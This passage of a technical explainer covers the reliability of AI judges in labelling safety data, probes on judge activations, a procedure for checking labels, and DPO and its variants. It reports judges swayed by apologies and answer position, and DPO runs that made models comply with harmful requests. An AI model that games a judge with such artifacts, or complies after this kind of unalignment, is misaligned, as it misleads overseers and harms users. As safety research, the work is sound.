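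In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among six AI judges using Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea behind kappa to more than two judges. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o mini's responses, in English and five other languages. About 300 of the requests were for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The table gives the English results.

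| Question about the response | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
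| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed on the helpfulness of 90% of responses in both groups, but that was little better than chance for regulated advice and far better than chance for violence. They agreed on whether regulated advice was safe no more often than chance would predict. The pattern was similar in the other languages, but the published figures for French and Farsi are identical on all six questions about regulated advice, so one set is probably a copying error.

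The study also found a judge that was consistent but useless on regulated advice. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict in all six languages 100% of the time because it called every response safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent. It called a bare prediction of a woman's credit score safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation, on the grounds that the response had no explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

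### What juries can and can't fix

Researchers often compensate for unreliable judges by taking a majority vote of several. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three such juries. The most robust combined Command R Plus, which was little affected by apologies, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which had opposite position biases. This jury was much less sensitive to artifacts than most single judges, though apologies and position still affected it. Its verdicts matched people's on 70% of pairs, against 71% for the best single judge. They chose the jury's members using results on the same data, so the improvement in robustness may be smaller on new pairs.

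Voting removes only the errors that the judges don't share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on pairs of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The average kappa was 0.445 between two judges but only 0.128 between a judge and people. Adding more judges brought the combined result closer to the judges' common view, not to the human one.

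The gap was much smaller when judges had something definite to check. In a second dataset, five judges scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation between two people on whether an answer met the requirements of its task, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective criteria. Many borderline safety decisions are similarly subjective, though these weren't safety labels.

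A vote can also overrule the judge that is following the instructions. In the experiment on regulated advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses unsafe and matched the other judges' safety verdicts only about 45% of the time. Its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The judges' instructions listed advice in regulated fields as an example of unsafe content, so Haiku arguably interpreted them best. When one judge disagrees with the rest, a developer should read its explanations before accepting the majority verdict.

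### Reading labels from a judge's activations

Another approach is to keep the judge but ignore its final answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still contains the information needed for the right one. They looked for it in the activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. Their method needs a judge whose weights are public, and it has three steps:

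1. Run the judge on each pair in both orders and record the activations at the point where it is about to give its verdict.
2. Combine the two orders to cancel position bias, and compress the result to 48 numbers.
3. Fit a probe, or small classifier, to predict the human label from those numbers.

The probe is a logistic regression:

P(A is better) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of 48 numbers, w holds a weight for each, and b is a constant. Training the probe sets only the 48 weights and b, and doesn't change the judge. An even smaller version uses one number per layer, which represents the verdict the model would give if its computation stopped at that layer.

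The researchers tested 50 open-weight judges on eight sets of human-labelled pairs. The table shows the average accuracy on four of these sets. The first column of figures is the surface-confound score, the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the two responses.

| Dataset | Length only | Judge's verdict | Average of both orders | Probe of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
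| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |

On the PKU safety pairs, averaging the two orders raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and the probe added another 3.9. On LLMBar, the probe raised accuracy from worse than guessing to 85%. The adversarial part of LLMBar is designed so that the worse answer looks better on the surface, and the better answer is usually shorter. Averaging the orders lowered accuracy there because position bias had partly hidden the judges' preference for longer answers.

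Picking the shorter answer is enough to score 80% on LLMBar, so the probe could have learned to do only that. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. About two fifths of the gain over the averaged verdict therefore depended on surface features, while the rest reflected something more useful.

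Across the eight datasets, the surface-confound score correlated strongly with how much a probe helped (rank correlation 0.90). The researchers suggest using a probe when the score is above about 75%. PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF both scored close to 50%, and on HH-RLHF the probe did worse than averaging the orders. A probe can also lower accuracy when labels are scarce. With only 256 human labels on the PKU pairs, probes on four judges averaged 59.2% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for the judges' ordinary verdicts. Fine-tuning the judges on the same labels with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, raised accuracy to 75.3%.

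Retraining a judge can make it less accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels from four datasets. Its accuracy on the PKU pairs fell from 71.6% to 56.9%, while a probe trained on the same labels left it almost unchanged at 70.7%. They didn't tune the training settings, so better settings might have avoided the drop.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then tested whether better labels make a better policy. They took labels for the same pairs from the judge's verdicts, the small per-layer probe and humans, then used DPO to train policies of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on each set. They scored each policy by its accuracy on held-out pairs labelled by humans.

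| Dataset, judge and policy | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B, 1.5B policy | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B, 3B policy | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B, 1.5B policy | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 9B, 1.5B policy | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B, 3B policy | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

The improvement is large on LLMBar, but the first result comes from 80 test pairs, and a policy that had learned to favour short answers would also have scored well. On RewardBench 2 the improvement is one to three points, and there was no difference in a second run of the last row. Neither dataset is mainly about safety, and accuracy on pairs doesn't measure the safety of what a policy writes. For ordinary safety data, averaging the two orders is the better place to start.

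### How far noisy human labels explain the low scores

A judge's measured accuracy is too low if some of the human labels are wrong. Let a be the judge's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. If the errors are random, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

A judge that is right 90% of the time scores 74% when a fifth of the labels are wrong. About 42% of the labels would have to be wrong for the same judge to score 56.4%, the average on the PKU pairs.

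That much noise is implausible, because the fine-tuned judges matched 75.3% of the PKU labels. At most 24.7% of the labels could then be wrong, and only if those judges were perfect. At that limit, the average judge's true accuracy would be about 63%, or 71% after averaging both orders. The limit assumes that the fine-tuned judges hadn't learned to copy the annotators' systematic mistakes. If they had, more of the labels could be wrong.

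The average includes some very weak judges, the smallest with 360 million parameters. The 24-billion-parameter judge scored 71.6% on the PKU pairs before any training. Its true accuracy would be 71.6% if none of the labels were wrong, and about 93% if 24.7% of them were. Wrong labels could therefore account for most of a good judge's apparent errors or for none of them, and the only way to find out is to have experts relabel a sample.

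In the most serious category in *Safer or Luckier?*, child sexual abuse material, specialists labelled each pair twice and agreed 97% of the time, while the best judge matched them on 78%. Noise in their labels explains very little of this gap. If 3% of the labels were wrong, correcting for that would raise the judge's score only to about 80%. Annotators and judges had to handle equally safe responses differently, which may explain more of the gap.

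The labels used to test a judge can also be wrong mostly in one direction. When Zhou and colleagues had people check 145 of their responses, about 8% of the original labels were wrong. Most of the errors they traced were role-play answers that had been labelled as refusals but contained usable harmful content. A judge that correctly marked these answers as harmful would have been scored as wrong.

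Comparing the judge with a second person is fairer than expecting it to agree with people 100% of the time. In the benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people labelled each of 90 responses for a particular kind of violation and agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge's kappa with people was within 0.05 of this value. With only 90 responses, the margin of error on the human agreement rate is more than six percentage points either way.

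### A checking procedure

These results point to a procedure that a developer can run on its own pairs before labelling the full dataset.

1. **Draw a sample from each type of harm.** Overall accuracy can hide a type on which the judge is guessing. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so at 80% accuracy 100 pairs give ±8 points, 200 give ±5.5 and 400 give ±4. A reasonable minimum is 200 pairs each for violence, self-harm, medical and financial advice, and any other type the dataset covers. Each major language needs a sample of its own. Half of every sample should be borderline requests and pairs of similar responses, with results reported separately for these.

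2. **Have two qualified people label every pair.** They should use the judge's written principles and the same rule for ties, and they shouldn't see its verdict. A third person settles disagreements. Eight types of harm at 200 pairs each come to 3,200 labels before any third opinions, or at least $3,200 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label. The developer then compares the judge's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other.

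3. **Test stability in both directions.** Run the judge three times on the same input to find its noise floor, then try two or three rewordings of the instructions. Next, reverse one rule and check that the verdicts it governs change. If they don't, the judge is probably using its own idea of safety.

4. **Add artifacts.** Take about 200 harmful responses and make copies with an opening apology, a refusal followed by the answer, a claim of educational use and a reflection on ethics. Compare each copy with its original in both orders. The judge should declare a tie or, if it can choose only A or B, give an average probability close to 50%. Then add the same text to the rejected response in pairs that the judge labelled correctly, and count how many verdicts flip. A flip rate clearly above the noise floor calls for new instructions or another judge.

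5. **Set a threshold for human review.** Sort the labelled pairs by the judge's confidence, after averaging both orders, and see where its accuracy becomes acceptable.

Suppose the results for 200 pairs on medical advice are as follows:

| Judge's confidence in its choice | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| 60–75% | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| 75–90% | 60 | 53 (88%) |
| Over 90% | 50 | 48 (96%) |

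If two experts agree on about 88% of these pairs, 75% is a sensible threshold. People would then label 45% of the medical pairs, and the judge's accuracy on the rest would be about 92%. The same threshold may be far too strict for violence, so each type of harm needs its own. The groups here are small, so it's worth confirming the threshold on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

A probe can provide the confidence score instead, but on the PKU pairs it was only slightly better than the judge's own confidence at identifying likely errors. Neither will catch a mistake that the judge makes confidently, as Llama Guard 4 did with the university claim, so people should also check a random few per cent of the pairs above the threshold throughout the labelling.

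## Training directly on the pairs with DPO

Once the labels have passed these checks, DPO can train the policy on them much as engineers fit a reward model, except that DPO calculates each response's score from the policy's own probabilities.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that reinforcement learning already uses. For a given prompt, the policy should maximise, on average over its own responses y,

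r(y) − β × ln(p_policy(y) / p_reference(y))

Here r(y) is the response's score, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, which appeared as τ in earlier formulas. This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

p_best(y) = p_reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p_reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over every possible response y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's score.

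We can show that this is the maximum by using the formula to replace r(y) in the objective, which gives β × ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and p_best. Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The objective is therefore highest only when the policy equals p_best.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal with a score of 1 and a harmful answer with a score of 0. The reference model refuses 20% of the time, and β is 0.5. The refusal gets a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48, and the harmful answer gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Z is the sum of these weights, 2.28, so the best policy refuses 1.48 / 2.28 = 65% of the time.

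With real prompts nobody can calculate Z, because it includes every text the model could write. The next step gets round this by solving the formula for the score:

r(y) = β × ln(p_best(y) / p_reference(y)) + β × ln Z

In the example, the first term is 0.59 for the refusal and −0.41 for the harmful answer, while β × ln Z is 0.41 for both. Adding the two terms recovers the scores of 1 and 0. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and β × ln Z cancels from that difference because Z is the same for both responses to a prompt. The first terms alone therefore give the same difference of 1.

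DPO then puts the policy in training in place of p_best. For each pair,

h = ln(p_policy(chosen) / p_reference(chosen)) − ln(p_policy(rejected) / p_reference(rejected))

margin = β × h

loss = −ln σ(margin)

Liu and colleagues point out that DPO is maximum likelihood estimation, the same procedure that fits a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's formula for the scores can represent any preferences that Bradley-Terry allows, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. This is because any set of scores fits the formula once a constant is added for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

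### One pair, worked through

The table shows the log-probabilities of two responses before and after some training, with β at 0.1.

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | −2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −60 | −10 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is zero, the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 50%, and the loss is 0.693. After training, h is −2 − (−10) = 8 and the margin is 0.8, which raises the predicted chance to 69% and lowers the loss to 0.371.

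The chosen response has nevertheless become about seven times less likely, since e² is 7.4. The loss fell because the rejected response became about 22,000 times less likely. Log-probabilities of −38 and −56 would have given the same loss, with the chosen response seven times more likely than at the start. A fall in the chosen response's probability during DPO is called likelihood displacement. It can make a model less safe if the lost probability goes to harmful answers.

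The gradient shows what each training step does:

gradient of the loss = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ ln p_policy(chosen) − ∇ ln p_policy(rejected)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. In a real model the two pushes interfere, because the same weights produce both responses and the responses often share whole phrases.

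The factor σ(−margin) controls the size of the step. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.31 once the margin reaches 0.8. If the policy has moved the wrong way and the margin is −2, the factor is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The appendix of their paper gives the factor with the sign of the margin reversed, which would give the most weight to pairs the policy already orders correctly.

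This weighting is a drawback when the judge makes mistakes. If most of the data train the policy to prefer careful partial answers, a pair in which the judge wrongly preferred a flat refusal will have a low or negative margin, so DPO will give it more weight than the correctly labelled pairs.

For soft labels, DPO can use the cross-entropy loss described earlier, with the margin as the gap between the scores. With a 60% label, the loss in the worked example would fall only from 0.693 to 0.691. The margin of 0.8 is above the best value for that label, 0.405, so the next step would reduce it.

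### β, learning rate, epochs and the reference model

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In the worked example, a β of 0.5 would turn the same change in probabilities into a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018, so moving further from the reference model would barely reduce the loss. With a β of 0.1, the log-probabilities would have to change five times as much to reach the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

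With hard labels, a wider margin always lowers the loss a little, so β alone doesn't determine where training stops. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data, also matter. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, reached gradually over the first 150 steps, with 64 pairs per step. Their dialogue model performed best fairly early in training and then declined slightly, which they thought might be over-optimization. It makes sense to save copies of the policy during training and test each one for safety, since the copy with the lowest loss may not be the safest.

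The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model that DPO starts from, and ideally that model also wrote the responses. When the original model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used that as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the data, but it is risky for safety pairs because the fine-tuning also teaches the model to imitate any chosen response that is harmful.

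### Assumptions that AI labels strain

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the data cover the responses that matter, and that training finds the exact optimum.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is the one AI labels are most likely to violate. It requires every response to have one hidden score, but such scores can't represent the preferences of a judge that are circular or that favour whichever response comes first. Drawing a different principle for each comparison, as in Constitutional AI, also mixes several sets of scores into one dataset.

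Consistent labels cause a further problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one response is certain to beat another only if the gap between their scores is infinite. Human labellers disagree on similar pairs, and their conflicting labels limit the gap. A judge that always prefers refusals gives no conflicting labels, so training on its hard labels can widen the gap without limit. Soft labels reduce this problem if the judge's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

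Coverage depends more on the source of the responses than on the source of the labels. The formula for p_best applies to every possible response, but a typical dataset contains only two per prompt, and the loss places no direct constraint on the others. AI labels affect coverage indirectly, by making it cheap both to relabel old datasets, whose responses may be unlike anything the current policy would write, and to label new samples from that policy.

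DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model share an objective, but neither reaches its exact optimum in practice, whatever the labels, because a real policy has limited capacity and trains on limited data for a few epochs. The two methods can therefore give different results. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can be better when data are scarce or the preference model is wrong, while DPO suits policies flexible enough to represent the preferences.

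### Variants of the loss

The table shows four of the best-known proposed changes to DPO. For KTO, s is ln(p_policy / p_reference) for a single response, z is the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model, and w is a weight that can differ between good and bad responses.

| Method | Loss | Labels | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(β × h) | Pairs | Yes |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | Pairs | Yes |
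| KTO | Good response: w × (1 − σ(β(s − z))); bad response: w × (1 − σ(β(z − s))) | Single responses | Yes |
| SimPO | −ln σ(β × gap in average log-probability per token − γ) | Pairs | No |
| ORPO | Imitation loss on the chosen response + λ × odds-ratio loss | Pairs | No |

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses margins that grow without limit. They argued that DPO loses a source of restraint when it removes the reward model. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they warned that the policy may end up giving the same answer every time. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted in Azar and colleagues' small synthetic experiment and IPO did not.

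IPO sets a target for h instead of rewarding every increase. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO would lower h in the worked pair from 8 towards 5. IPO also doesn't assume Bradley-Terry preferences. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that it can therefore handle circular preferences, which is useful when the judge is inconsistent.

IPO still doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not the probability of either. If the log-probability of the chosen response in the worked pair fell to −45 and that of the rejected one to −60, h would be 5 and the loss zero, even though the chosen response would be 148 times less likely than before.

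A fixed target can also be too low. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach its target and still leave the rejected response more probable, if the reference model gave that response a high enough probability relative to the preferred one. If a harmful answer starts with a log-probability 20 higher than the safe one, raising h by 5 still leaves it 15 higher, which makes the harmful answer about three million times as likely. A developer would need a smaller β for such pairs, or better fine-tuning before preference training.

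Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need pairs, only a label marking each response as good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In the loss, a good response gains value when its probability has grown by more than the reference point z, and a bad response gains value when its probability has grown by less.

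KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad, so it suits a judge that scores responses individually. If all eight of a policy's answers to a prompt are harmful, there is no safe answer to pair them with, but KTO can still use them as bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when it trained on the same pairs split into single examples. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. GPT-4 judged the models on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so the scores don't isolate safety.

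KTO also gives less weight than DPO to labels that strongly contradict the policy. At a margin of −4, DPO's weighting factor is 98% of its maximum. When the corresponding quantity in KTO's loss is −4, the slope is only 7% of its maximum, because the σ curve is nearly flat there. This limits the damage from a badly wrong label, but it also slows learning from a correct label that contradicts what the policy usually does, such as one that marks a safe answer as desirable when the policy usually answers that prompt dangerously.

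SimPO (simple preference optimization) and ORPO drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount, γ. If the chosen response in the worked pair has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 30, their averages after training are −2.1 and −2.0. DPO's margin for this pair is positive, but SimPO still scores the rejected response slightly higher. Because the loss has no reference model, keeping the policy close to its starting point depends on a low learning rate and early stopping.

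ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a loss with two parts: one trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the other compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. The imitation part counteracts likelihood displacement. But because it trains the model to copy every chosen response, those responses need to be safe in themselves, not just safer than the rejected ones.

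### Which loss gives the safest model

The original DPO experiments leave this question open. Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, but GPT-4 judged the resulting answers on helpfulness.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared DPO, KTO and ORPO on LLaMA-7B and Qwen2. They trained the models on ordinary instructions and about 10,800 human-labelled safety pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. The table shows how often the models accepted harmful requests from two datasets not used in training.

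| Method | LLaMA-7B, BeaverTails | LLaMA-7B, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |

DPO was by far the safest of the three methods on LLaMA-7B, but on Qwen2 the safest was KTO. So the paper's main conclusion, that DPO excels in safety, applies to only one of its two models. The reversal is much too large to be chance, given 700 and 1,000 test requests.

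The training settings may explain some of it. Janiak and colleagues list a β of 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO, and a learning rate for ORPO eight times that of the other two. The only method they mention tuning is their reinforcement learning method. Models trained with any of the three methods rarely refused harmless requests, but these requests were ordinary rather than borderline, so the result provides little evidence about over-refusal.

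A second comparison, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used pairs written by GPT-4o. For each harmful prompt, GPT-4o was told to write a safe response and an unsafe one, so the labels came from the instructions and no judge compared the responses. Training used four languages and testing used ten. Qwen-3-8B's average attack success rate was 22% before training and 19% to 20% after training with DPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO. LLaMA-3-8B changed much more. Its results on the MultiJail test set are below, along with its accuracy on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test with four options per question.

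| Method | Attack success, ten languages | Without Swahili | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.2% | 15.8% | 48.2% |
| Imitating the safe responses | 8.5% | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO | 8.4% | 3.5% | 41.5% |
| rDPO, a variant for noisy labels | 6.1% | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| KTO | 7.0% | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| ORPO | 11.1% | 3.7% | 34.9% |
| SimPO | 11.1% | 3.7% | 35.3% |

rDPO and KTO look clearly safer than ORPO and SimPO on the ten-language average almost entirely because of Swahili. Swahili wasn't among the training languages, and attack success there ranged from 30% to 77%. Without it, every method averages between 2.9% and 3.8% (third column).

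The methods differed more in how much they reduced general ability. DPO lowered the model's MMMLU score by about seven points and KTO by about 14, while rDPO lowered it to below the 25% expected from guessing. The rDPO model's accuracy on mathematics problems dropped only from 56.0% to 51.9%, so it may have kept its knowledge but stopped answering multiple-choice questions in the expected format.

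ORPO has the weakest results across these studies. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), it reduced Llama-3.2-3B's average score on eight kinds of general task from 6.33 to 2.12, while DPO, KTO and SimPO left it between 6.31 and 6.62. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ORPO scored 5.41, compared with 7.28 to 7.39 for the other three. But it did no worse than DPO on SmolLM-3B, so the drop in score depends on the model and perhaps on the training settings.

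Neither safety comparison included IPO or used labels from a judge that compared two responses. The closest evidence on imperfect labels comes from the earlier study that used probes to extend a few human labels to more data. It found DPO more sensitive to labelling errors than the other methods it tested. DPO with soft labels is still a reasonable starting point, because it lowered MMMLU scores the least of the methods in the table. KTO is the obvious alternative when the judge scores single responses or when many prompts have no safe answer. A fair comparison of the two needs to test each with several values of β and several learning rates, because the published rankings vary between models.

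## How DPO can lower its loss and make a model less safe

DPO's loss depends only on how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as in the numerical example above. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, if both responses become less likely, others must become more likely, and the loss doesn't directly limit which ones.

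*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of likelihood displacement. It is benign when probability moves from the chosen response to others about as good, such as a refusal in different words. It is catastrophic when probability moves to much worse responses, such as harmful answers.

### How preferring No to Never can produce Yes

Razin and colleagues began with a single prompt and one-word responses. The prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement about ends justifying means. They fine-tuned three small models to answer such prompts in one word, then ran 100 steps of DPO on that prompt, with "No" as the chosen response and "Never" as the rejected one.

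In all eight stable training runs of OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 40 percentage points within five steps. The probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1% over training.

The rise in "Yes" didn't last, and by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a "no" token with a leading space, which means the same as the chosen response. In at most three of ten Gemma-2B runs, a form of "yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability early in training. The example shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of its training label, but in these runs the effect was mostly temporary.

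The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It stores a list of numbers, or vector, for every token in its vocabulary, and computes another vector from the text so far. A token's score is the dot product of the two. With one-word responses, DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The score of any token z then changes in proportion to

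W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

where W is a token's vector. Suppose each vector has just two numbers, one for negation and one for everyday use. The values below are invented, and the last column is rounded.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | +1.6 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | (1.2, 0) | −0.48 | 10% | 1% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2.4 | 20% | 38% |

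"No" and "Never" both express negation, so subtracting one vector from the other nearly cancels that shared meaning. The difference mostly reflects everyday use, which "No" shares with "Yes". The loss has fallen because "No" has gone from 7 to 56 times as likely as "Never", but "Yes" has gained the most probability.

### Training on pairs of refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in safety training. They took 435 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse, and used 85% of them (about 370) for training. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these prompts.

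Each policy wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals beat non-refusals. When both responses were of the same type, a small reward model picked the winner. The researchers then ran DPO for one pass through the pairs, with β at 0.1, aiming only to make the policies refuse more.

On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the held-out prompts.

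In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. For example, when asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama gave two short refusals that both ended by offering other help. DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, and the preferred one also became less likely because the two were so similar. After training, the model wrote the email instead of refusing.

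For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure this overlap with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_c be the sum of the vectors that the model computes at each position of the chosen response, and S_r the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = S_c · S_r − S_c · S_c

The first term estimates how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. The second estimates how much training on the chosen response raises its probability. A high score therefore predicts displacement.

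The derivation simplifies how a real model learns, so the researchers tested the score on UltraFeedback. They trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the high-scoring group, lost less in the middle group and gained probability in the low-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement.

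They then scored the safety pairs with a length-adjusted version of the score and kept only the 5% with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. They also tried adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses, and training on a separate set of pairs in which people had labelled one response a refusal and the other a non-refusal. The middle columns show the average change in the chosen response's log-probability.

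| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus a supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised loss |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the other remedy did, even though the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability, presumably to other refusals. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

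Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest CHES scores, and training on either type alone reduced refusals. Developers can therefore probably avoid much of the problem by dropping pairs of near-identical refusals, which they can identify from the judge's labels alone. Pairs that compare a careful partial answer with a refusal are still worth keeping, to limit over-refusal.

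### Later evidence

Other researchers have often seen the fall in probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still called displacement a critical issue, and linked it to pairs in which the responses are similar or the winner is ambiguous.

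*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments in which one training step on a pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, but barely affected unrelated responses. If lowering a response's probability spreads in the same way, training on a pair with a rejected refusal would also make similar refusals less likely.

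However, a fall in the chosen response's probability doesn't always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, fine-tuned eight pretrained models on ordinary instructions and then ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. DPO was among the safest methods they tested, even though the chosen responses became much less likely in Gemma-2, the only model for which they plotted these probabilities. DPO also increased over-refusal and made answers poorer.

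The difference may come from how the models behaved before DPO. Razin and colleagues' models already refused most harmful requests, so many of the rejected responses were refusals, and making those less likely freed probability for harmful answers. The models in *Suan* had no earlier safety training, so making their harmful answers less likely would free probability for refusals.

Self-generated pairs produced the safest models in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so training on them doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. Those pairs combined the best and worst of the policy's own responses, which should differ more than two responses would if they were the only ones sampled.

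Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a loss that limits how far each response can move:

loss = −ln σ(ln p(chosen) − ln p(rejected) + τ) + β × the sum of ln cosh(½ × ln(p_policy / p_reference)) over both responses

Here p without a subscript is the policy's probability, and τ is set to 1. The cosh term is zero when a response's probability hasn't changed and grows if it moves either way. It therefore also penalises the intended fall in the rejected response's probability, so β has to be small enough to allow that fall. The method nearly matched DPO on safety and over-refused less. But Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings and ran the other methods with published defaults, which favours their method.

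### Safety that depends on the opening words

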